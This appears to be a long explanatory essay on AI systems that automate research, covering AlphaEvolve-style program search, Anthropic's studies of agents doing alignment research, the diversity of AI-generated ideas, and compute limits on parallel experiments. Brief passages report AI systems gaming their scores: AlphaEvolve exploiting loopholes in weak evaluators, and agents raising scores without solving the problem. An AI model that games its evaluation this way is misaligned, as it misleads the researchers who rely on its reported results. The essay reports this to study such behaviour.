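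Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report in *ShinkaEvolve* that their system needed only 150 programs to find this packing. It tries to avoid wasting trials on near-copies. If a new program's code closely resembles that of an existing program, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system can reject the new program before running it. ShinkaEvolve also uses a bandit algorithm to give more work to the language models whose changes have improved scores the most.

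### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, including some they tried only briefly. It matched the best known result on most, beat it on several and fell short on others. On average, preparing a problem took a few hours at most. They found that AlphaEvolve did best when an answer needed the right combination of standard ideas and nobody had spent the time to find it. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

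They also tested what happens when more of the work runs in parallel. The test problem asks how low the peak can be when a non-negative function is combined with itself by an operation called convolution. They ran AlphaEvolve with 2, 5, 10 or 20 threads. Each thread called the model separately, but all of them could build on the best answers found so far. Runs with 20 threads beat the previous record much sooner than runs with two, but they used more calls in total and so cost more money, probably because proposals made at the same moment can't build on one another. The results were noisy, and the averages come from 100 runs with two threads but only 10 with 20 threads.

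On the same problem, they compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per unit of text read and 30 times less per unit written. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If its calls were about as long, it solved the problem for between a seventh and a fifteenth of the cost, and beating the published record took only a few dollars. But on a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate answers. The bell-curve model of idea quality predicts this pattern.

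Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheap models occasionally. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheap models' ideas are worse on average but add variety.

The harder problem, on Nikodym sets, was also the clearest test of expert advice. In a plane with q² points and q points on every line, a Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point in the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The team then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually several that left out the full amount. When q is 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2)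 is about a million.

The hint worked only because mathematicians already knew the answer, which they never do at the frontier of research. But the team also reports that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it than when someone else did, and that good advice almost always improved the result significantly.

Experts also design the evaluator. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful because it rises gradually. A count of touching cylinders would give the search little guidance, since most small moves leave it unchanged. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in poor evaluators, such as one that checked only selected points to test whether a function was positive.

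### Can random sampling do as well?

All of these systems choose which programs to build on, and that choice might matter less than their developers assume. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They gave each method $20 of model calls for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Since AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, they used ShinkaEvolve as the evolutionary system. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and a prompt with minimal expert knowledge.

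The simplest method, random sampling, sends the same prompt to the model up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. A sequential version writes programs in batches of 20 and starts afresh after ten batches. After the first batch, the prompt for each new program contains three programs chosen at random from those in the previous batch that ran successfully, along with their scores. Neither method gives high-scoring programs a better chance of being built on.

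Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential version did so on six. Two of the problems in each count were ties, on which all three methods found the same answer. Compared with AlphaEvolve's published results, random sampling did at least as well on two problems, ShinkaEvolve on three and the sequential version on four. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help. These are six of the nine problems:

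| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Smallest triangle formed by any three of 11 points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
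| Sums and differences of sets of numbers | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Peak of a function combined with itself | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

The comparison has weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because the experiments were expensive, and results vary a lot between runs. On the sphere problem, all three $20 methods stopped far below the record, so their similar results are weak evidence of which would do best with more money. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at much larger budgets. They cite later work, costing hundreds of dollars per experiment, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

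They also ran OpenEvolve, another open-source system, though with different models. After 300 rounds of circle packing, it had reached 2.541, the same score as the crude 5 × 5 grid with one extra circle, so it probably never moved beyond that layout.

### Hints and reformulations

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing gives the best known total, recommends circles of different sizes with the larger ones near the centre, and names suitable optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve found its record packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three runs with a prompt that contained minimal expert knowledge. Six runs are weak evidence, because four successes would split this way by chance one time in five if the hints made no difference. But the result agrees with what happened on Nikodym sets, so some of ShinkaEvolve's efficiency in finding a record with 150 programs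 may come from the expertise in its prompt.

The same hints made the simpler methods worse. Random sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and the sequential version's fell from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their own system tended to make.

The largest gain came from changing the problem. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a combination of waves. Beyond some distance from zero, neither goes negative, and the inequality limits how short those distances can be. Each example function gives an upper bound on the constant in the inequality, and a smaller bound is better. The usual formulation builds these functions from a few standard polynomials with three adjustable coefficients. Searching over those coefficients lowered the bound from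 0.3523 to 0.3521. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods stopped at 0.3521, which suggests that this search space contains nothing much better.

Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors and added four more of them. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached a limit of 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the limit roughly 20 times as much as searching within the old one had.

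Shrinking the search space of three other problems, for example by allowing only circles with a radius of at most 0.1, made all the methods perform worse by similar amounts. So the search space does seem to limit how well the methods can do. However, only the uncertainty inequality shows a gain from enlarging the space, and a factor of 20 may be unusual.

### Who supplies the search space?

These experiments support broad search within a given space. On several problems, independent sampling with no judgement about which program to improve did as well as a system with dozens of settings. But when Novikov and colleagues switched off evolution in AlphaEvolve, giving the model the same starting program every time, results were significantly worse on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its evolutionary system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on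 six of nine problems at equal budgets. Developers ran both comparisons on their own systems, but the results are a reason to expect that building on good programs matters more on harder problems, where a good answer takes many successive improvements.

The evidence clearly indicates that people choose the search space. Gómez-Serrano and Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve first set records, and advised Google DeepMind on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours per problem, which may be partly because mathematical constructions often come with an obvious score.

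Some systems now adjust part of their own set-up. AlphaEvolve can evolve the instructions in its prompts, ShinkaEvolve periodically condenses what worked into recommendations for later prompts, and *ExpEvolve* keeps a memory of ideas and explores new ones when progress stalls. These features change how a system proposes programs, but the jump to 0.3482 required a different evaluator. To make that jump on its own, a system would have to work out that three coefficients were too few, write a new evaluator, and show that its answers still answered the original question. The last step is essential because a system that can rewrite its evaluator can also get a better score by making the problem easier.

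### Chips, kernels and scheduling

Engineering problems often come with a ready-made score, such as running time, that is close to what a company wants. In Google's data centers, for example, spare processors go to waste when their machine runs out of memory. AlphaEvolve started from the formula that Google's job scheduler used to rank machines for each new job, and a simulator scored new formulas on records of past workloads. The winning formula, which takes a few lines of code, also beat the old one on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, so Google adopted it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. A bad formula could have done little damage, because the formula only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job.

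FunSearch had earlier found a better rule for a simpler version of this task, packing items into as few bins as possible as they arrive. In a test with 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard rule that puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space.

AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small piece of heavily used code, that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The search measured running time on real chips for half of the typical matrix shapes, and the team checked the result on the other half. The new code ran 23% faster than the experts' version and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers would have needed months. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, though Google's ordinary design tools found the same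 saving independently.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that Google now regularly uses the system to help design its next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what to remove from a computer's fast temporary memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It also made Google's Spanner database write 20% less extra data. These are the company's own accounts of its successes, and without a count of the projects that failed, we can't calculate how often the system succeeds.

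## Do teams of AI researchers need humans to choose their directions?

AlphaEvolve depends on people to set up its searches. Agents that run whole experiments can take over more of this work, because they can read papers, invent a method and decide what to try after a failure. Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme tested how much human direction such agents need, and their results differ.

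### Nine agents and one score

The April 2026 study is about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The goal is to get the strong model to do better than the weak one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

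PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C is the accuracy it reaches with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 65%, the PGR is 0.25.

Wen and colleagues used two small open models, one about eight times the size of the other, and data in which the model picks the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

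The comparison favors the agents. The people only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may be due to the winner's curse. In both Anthropic studies, the researchers caught some agents raising their score without solving the problem, and excluded those results.

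Anthropic then tried the agents' two best methods on new subjects. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human score on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

In the test on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this test used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe a method that had scored 0.78 in the original search, so they may never have tested the 0.97 method at full scale. The tested method relies on the untrained model's own preferences between two answers. On Anthropic's production data, those preferences were too weak to correct the labels, though the team tried only one way of measuring them.

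### Vague directions and ready-made ideas

Each of the nine agents began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or thinking about reweighting the training data. A second team of nine got no suggestions. Its members soon settled on similar ideas and finished at a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score of 0.23. The team with suggestions improved faster and finished at 0.97, so about 60% of its lead over the human researchers didn't depend on the suggestions.

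To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, distillation and data filtering. At each point in the search they computed the Shannon entropy of the agents' current ideas,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If all nine agents work in one family, H is 0. If four work in one family, three in a second and two in a third, H is about 1.5 bits. If each works in a different family, H is about 3.2 bits. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without suggestions, as its agents crowded into a few families such as self-training. The team with suggestions avoided this collapse.

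The study's weak point is that it ran only one team of each kind. Two teams with identical instructions might also have finished far apart, and without repeat runs we can't tell how far.

The agents made much slower progress with more detailed guidance. During development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance and gave those to the agents. The pool leaned heavily towards a few directions, again including self-training, because the model that wrote it had the same prior as the agents. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but didn't work. An agent with a vague direction drops such an idea after the first bad sign, while an agent assigned the idea keeps using compute on it.

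A fixed workflow hurt results for a similar reason. When the researchers prescribed the steps from proposal to full training run, agents rushed into compute-heavy runs. Without a prescribed workflow, they tended to test the idea's main assumption in a small experiment first.

Wen and colleagues also compared agents that read their own training logs with an evolutionary search that chose ideas by PGR alone. Suppose a promising method scores terribly because its updates to the model grow out of control. A search that uses only the score may abandon the whole direction. An agent that reads the log can see the cause, change the settings and rerun the method, so it learns much more from each trial. The researchers saw these patterns across many development runs but didn't confirm them at full scale.

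Some results do count against expert taste. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only training examples whose labels fit the pattern of similar examples. Another, at 0.68, trains first on the examples the weak teacher is most confident about and then on all of them. Five methods that the researchers describe in detail work in different ways and score between 0.62 and 0.93. When so many directions produce good results, a poor choice of direction does little harm, which may partly explain why broad exploration did so well on this problem.

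### Thirty ideas from experienced researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved on to ten known faults in language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to improve a small model.

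The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. It combines three to five benchmarks by geometric mean, so a method that leaves even one of them unimproved scores zero. A method also scores zero if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

Twenty-eight human researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the faults, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. They spent up to eight hours on each idea. Chen and colleagues then carried out the ideas as written.

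The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. It closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. On three faults, no human idea scored above zero. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours). Five agents use roughly $130 of model calls in that time, at about $4 an hour each, not counting GPUs. One human idea could cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

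But the humans never saw a result, so they couldn't fix bad settings or drop harmful parts, as the agents did constantly. The agents also tested about 150 methods per fault, while people supplied about four ideas. If both sides drew independent ideas from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues are right not to treat the result as a direct comparison, but it is good evidence that many tested attempts beat a few untested ones.

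In a second, more direct test of who should choose the direction, Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs, each started from one human idea, with 30 runs in which the agents chose for themselves. Agents given a human idea had to carry it out faithfully first, and could then improve it or, after a fair try, abandon it. Both groups reached similar scores.

Giving each agent a different human idea didn't help either. An experiment on jailbreaks compared seven teams with no human idea, seven whose members shared one, and seven whose five members each had a different one. The teams with five ideas started with more variety, at 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea, but this lead disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of ten methods from one family and one from another. The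 teams without a human idea finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

These agents still relied on much human judgement. Before each run, four other agents compiled a survey of published methods, which every team read. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from one run on sycophancy, the best score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. People also chose the faults and the benchmarks, and methods that agents tuned on a single benchmark mostly failed on others. So the study shows that one more human idea adds little once agents have read the field's papers. Chen and colleagues likewise say that the test doesn't show whether human ideas help.

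The August methods also generalised better beyond the search than April's did. On all ten faults, the top method improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The agent was optimising for the same audit that produced those figures, so they probably overstate how well it did.

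### When convergence costs something

The August agents converged on similar methods even more than the undirected April team. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But across the ten faults, the variety of methods didn't correlate with the score.

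The August results may differ from April's because the August faults already had a well-known remedy in the literature, so it made sense for agents to crowd around it. Weak-to-strong supervision had no such remedy, since existing methods scored only about 0.2. The April agents also did well with vague directions and badly with specific ideas, and the August test used only specific ideas. Nobody has yet tested vague directions on the August problems. April's large effect could also be partly luck, since the August comparison used far more runs.

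*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the study, reports that the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. The paper attributes this to an early exploratory phase, which would be a reason to value early variety. But independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero would produce the same pattern, because the best of the first 37 draws averages about 80% of the best of 150. Variety also stayed near half of its maximum throughout the runs, drifting down only slightly, so the early and late phases weren't very different.

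Sharing results didn't seem to do harm. When Chen and colleagues switched off the forum where agents read one another's findings, the best score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The debate about communication in research groups needs this kind of experiment, but they ran it only once per condition.

Agents can produce the same ideas without any contact with each other. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested agents on real AI research problems, including continual learning, in which a model has to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In more than 20 runs, every method followed the same template of training a small add-on to the model and penalising changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, although the methods had different names, such as SACL and CoSiLoRA.

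On another task, by contrast, *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) found that eight runs with the same model and starting point levelled off for long stretches at very different scores. Each run kept refining ideas within its own small region, which the paper calls an idea basin, and some never reached the better approaches that other runs had found. Restarting the search would help here, as it does on a moderately rugged landscape, but on the continual learning problem it would mostly produce the same template again.

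### How far AI ideas range

Studies that collect ideas without carrying them out can cover many more fields. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* collected 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas, using five agent designs and five language models. Each agent was given five related papers and prompted to come up with something novel. The study converted every idea and paper into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distances between these lists.

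| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in one research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score (for AI ideas, that of the most similar human papers) | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI agents mostly found new ways to approach existing questions. While 90.4% of their ideas brought in a new method, only 10.5% asked a question that was absent from the starting papers. Mixing models added little variety. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, still closer together than human papers. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, had the narrowest range, at 0.518, although its ideas matched human work on the citation measure.

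The gaps are real but modest, and the set-up may explain some of them. The human authors could draw on years of other reading, while the agents had five papers and, in most designs, a search tool. The tool widened the range of ideas, since agents without it stayed closest to the starting papers. Ideas may also look more alike than they are when one model writes them all in the same format. Four of the five models were small open ones, far from the best available.

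*IdeaTaste* compared agents' proposals with papers from 2026, using how closely those papers matched one another as the human baseline. The agents reached about 26% of that baseline in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The match was low partly because each group had only 300 proposals to compare with up to 5,188 papers. But when the researchers enlarged some groups to up to 17 times their size, so that there were as many proposals as papers, the match levelled off well below the human baseline.

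This is the most direct evidence against breadth at the stage of proposing ideas. In machine learning systems, for example, K2 Horizon's proposals scored 49 out of 100 for variety without an assigned topic. With assigned topics and access to one another's proposals, they scored 84.6, almost equal to the 85.0 of human papers. Yet their match with human ideas rose only from 0.9 to 1.3, compared with 13.6 among the papers themselves.

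The proposals with no human counterpart might still have been good ideas that people had overlooked, so eleven reviewers compared 96 proposals with 96 papers without being told which were which. Reviewers gave the papers 71 out of 100 for expected success and the proposals 50. Proposals with no human counterpart scored 47, and those that matched a paper scored 54. The blinding was poor, since reviewers correctly labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written. The scores were also guesses made before any experiment, and the April researchers' guesses of this kind were wrong for many of their agents' directions.

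### Ways to widen the range

Running more copies of the same agent adds little variety to the ideas proposed. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) grouped the proposals in a model-training task by their wording. One generalist agent produced the equivalent of 39.3 distinct groups, and ten parallel agents with identical prompts produced 41.1. A team of specialists with different roles produced 74.1 and no near-duplicates. Some of that increase may come from differences in vocabulary rather than ideas, because an agent with a specialist role will use specialist words.

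Discussion among agents makes their ideas seem slightly more novel. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a simulated scientific community whose ideas scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single-agent system. It also cites evidence that the clustering of ideas may be a structural property of current models, which adding agents wouldn't fix.

AI help can also make people's work more alike, even while improving each person's work. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) proposes generating several ideas for each researcher, then choosing among them across the whole group so that the final ideas overlap less but still suit each researcher.

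Another approach is to reject familiar ideas. Chen and colleagues repeated two of their searches but let agents train only methods that an AI judge found surprising. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Human ideas scored 36 and 41. Benchmark scores improved on sycophancy and stayed about the same on power seeking. In simulated conversations that tested for these behaviors, the novel method was much safer on power seeking. On sycophancy, it was worse than the ordinary method and barely better than no training.

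Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ from one another, instead of a single best one. It grew out of the same work as novelty search. *IDEAgent* (2026) applies it to research ideas. One agent writes a proposal, and others score it for soundness, clarity and how far it goes beyond obvious extensions of earlier work. Another agent compares it with the accepted, superseded and rejected ideas. A proposal needs at least 60 out of 100 on every criterion to enter the collection, and one that narrowly misses on quality is revised once. Later versions of an idea replace the original, so revising an idea doesn't add another to the collection.

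IDEAgent's measure of success, Yield, is the size of the largest set of ideas that all pass a quality threshold and all differ from one another. A system therefore can't score well with fifty versions of one good idea or fifty different bad ones. Across 32 computer science topics, IDEAgent's Yield was 3.89 times that of the best alternative. It also produced at least one acceptable idea on eight times as many topics, which means the alternative did this on at most four.

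The multiple is large partly because the alternatives did so badly. Language models also did all the judging, and nobody ran the proposed experiments. In *IdeaTaste*, the proposals came closest to human papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success, so a judge that reads only the text may miss their main weakness.

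## What limits how many experiments can run at once?

Even a varied set of ideas has little value until someone tests them, and AI seems to be lowering the cost of research labour faster than the cost of tests. DeBardeleben (2026) reports in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday. Agents can write the code for an experiment and analyse its results, but they can't add nights to a telescope's schedule. In AI research, the scarce resource is computing power.

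### A fixed computing budget

Suppose a laboratory has 100 GPUs for 30 days, or 72,000 GPU-hours, at $2 per GPU-hour. Also suppose an agent spends half an hour on each trial. Agents cost $4 an hour in Anthropic's August study, so the agent's time would cost $2 per trial.

| Size of each trial | Trials the budget allows | Computing cost per trial | Agent's share of the total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
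| 5 minutes on one GPU | 864,000 | $0.17 | 92% |
| 2 hours on one GPU | 36,000 | $4 | 33% |
| 1 day on 8 GPUs | 375 | $384 | 0.5% |
| 3 days on all 100 GPUs | 10 | $14,400 | 0.01% |
| 30 days on all 100 GPUs | 1 | $144,000 | 0.001% |

A large run would need more of the agent's attention, but even 100 hours of it would cost only $400. Making agents free would therefore save a lot of money in a five-minute loop like Karpathy's, but almost none in a laboratory that tests ideas in three-day runs. The budget would allow up to 727 GPU-hours for each of the 99 trials needed at a base rate of 3%, but only 24 for each of the 2,995 trials needed at 0.1%.

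Agents that wait for each training run to finish test very few ideas. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at about one to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy tasks. The researchers' system at Meta gave each of eight agents its own GPU and let them work without waiting for one another, which raised the number of experiments about eightfold.

When runs are short, the agents themselves can become the limit. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested a team of agents on training a small language model, and moving from one GPU to four made each experiment only 2.18 times as fast. Extra GPUs couldn't shorten the time the agents spent reasoning and handling files. The figure implies that this time was about 28% of the one-GPU total, so unlimited GPUs would give at most a 3.6-fold speed-up.

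Poor organisation can also waste computing. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which ran over a thousand agent sessions at once, about five requests were waiting for each GPU while the GPUs were only 13% busy. Each agent reserved a GPU while its code was still compiling on a CPU. After a restart that fixed this and changed several other things, the same GPUs evaluated 3.6 times as many candidates per hour. Adding agents would probably only have lengthened the queue, though the team didn't test this.

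### Can labour replace computing?

A researcher with little computing can think harder about which experiments to run. If that works well, labour can replace computing, partly through good taste. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which a firm raises its ratio of computing to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

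Suppose a laboratory gets ten times the labour but no more computing. In a standard formula that weights labour and computing equally, research effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58. If σ is 0.5, it rises only 1.8-fold and can't more than double, however much labour the laboratory adds. If σ is 0, it doesn't rise at all.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they counted raw computing, and −0.10 when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a firm could run. σ can't be negative in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

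The estimates disagree because computing got cheaper while experiments got larger. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a full-size experiment becomes ten times more expensive relative to wages. Over the period, the firms spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If the input is measured as raw computing, they spent a larger share on something that got cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. If it is measured as full-size experiments, they spent a larger share on something that got more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

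We can't tell from the data which count is right. There are only 27 observations, and the estimate of 2.58 falls to 0.89 when computing prices are calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every firm used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the estimate based on full-size experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for 2024, with 90% of OpenAI's research computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, but nobody outside the companies seems to know the ratio well.

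Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. The best test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing. A much cheaper one would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Agents complicate the distinction between labour and computing, because they run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

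### What duplicated effort costs

Even with unlimited computing, two teams may have the same idea. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, but a second copy of the same discovery is almost worthless. Charles Jones allowed for this in a 1995 growth model, long before his work on recipes. Cunningham and colleagues apply the model to AI, where one version is

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β).

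Here L is the amount of research labour, A is how efficient AI algorithms already are, and β measures how much harder further improvements become. The exponent λ, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. If λ is 1, there is no duplication, and ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make progress 5.6 times as fast, and if λ is 0.5, 3.2 times. Making progress ten times as fast would take about 22 times as many researchers if λ is 0.75, and 100 times as many if λ is 0.5.

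These figures assume that computing power grows along with labour. If it doesn't, and σ and λ are both 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by ten multiplies research effort by 1.8 and speeds up progress by only about 35%.

### Trammell's ceiling

In this formula, every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell thinks that is implausible. A robot factory's productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join it, because people have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

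Besides duplicated ideas, he gives two reasons for a ceiling. Experiments have serial depth, meaning that some steps must wait for earlier ones, as each stage of a training run does. Researchers also have to coordinate by making plans that don't overlap, learning from one another's results and combining their work. He calls anything that raises the ceiling, such as software that organises teams of agents, "parallelization technology".

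How much a huge population of AI researchers would speed up progress then depends on how fast this technology improves:

1. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and the usual models hold.
2. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates explosively, but later.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

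Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period would separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find over time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit.

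### Experiments with more agents

No published study appears to have run exactly this test, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They ran up to 100 agents, all using the same small open model, for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, ranging from speeding up GPU code to writing formal proofs. When the agents worked separately, the first 20 achieved 60 to 94% of the gain from about 100. When they all shared one forum, scores rose at first as agents were added, but fell between 64 and 100 agents on all four tasks tested this way.

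Dividing the agents into small teams worked better. Ten teams of ten, each with its own forum, beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30% on those four tasks, and beat 100 agents working separately on ten of the 12 tasks. Teams did worse when one agent managed the others. The researchers ran only one set of ten teams on each task.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a training task much like Trammell's. Four separate agents did no better on it than one agent with the same total budget, although they did better on three other tasks. But each of the four had only a quarter of that budget, so the result doesn't show what four times as many agents would achieve in the same time.

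In *Agensh* (2026), 128 cooperating agents scored about 49% higher than one agent at reproducing existing software. Someone had already decided what that software should do, so the task leaves out much of what makes research hard to divide. None of these results gives a value for λ, because a score on a fixed scale isn't a rate of progress.

### Ten in sequence or ten at once

Suppose a training run becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds some limit, and the limit is equally likely to be any of 1,024 settings. Each run shows only whether the tested setting is too high. Ten runs made one after another can each halve the remaining possibilities, leaving one. Ten runs at once can only divide the settings into 11 ranges of about 93 each. In general, r rounds of k simultaneous runs can distinguish (k + 1)^r possibilities.

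| How ten runs are arranged | Ranges they can distinguish | Settings left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 10 | 11 | 93 |
| 2 rounds of 5 | 36 | 28 |
| 5 rounds of 2 | 243 | 4 |
| 10 rounds of 1 | 1,024 | 1 |

Finding the limit in a single round would take 1,023 runs, about a hundred times as many.

Running experiments in sequence matters much less when one result gives no information about the next. If each of many unrelated approaches has a 10% chance of working, testing them one at a time takes ten tests and ten rounds on average. Testing ten per round takes about 15 tests but only about 1.5 rounds, which is worthwhile if each test uses few resources. Scherer (1966) analysed this tradeoff in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* for projects with many possible approaches, each unlikely to succeed.

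A clever design can sometimes remove the disadvantage of working in parallel. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 data files is corrupt and spoils any run that uses it. A researcher can number the files in binary and start ten runs at once, each leaving out every file that has a 1 in a particular digit. A run succeeds only if the corrupt file has a 1 in that run's digit, so the ten results give the file's number. This works because each run tests half the files. The researcher has to think of the design before starting any runs.

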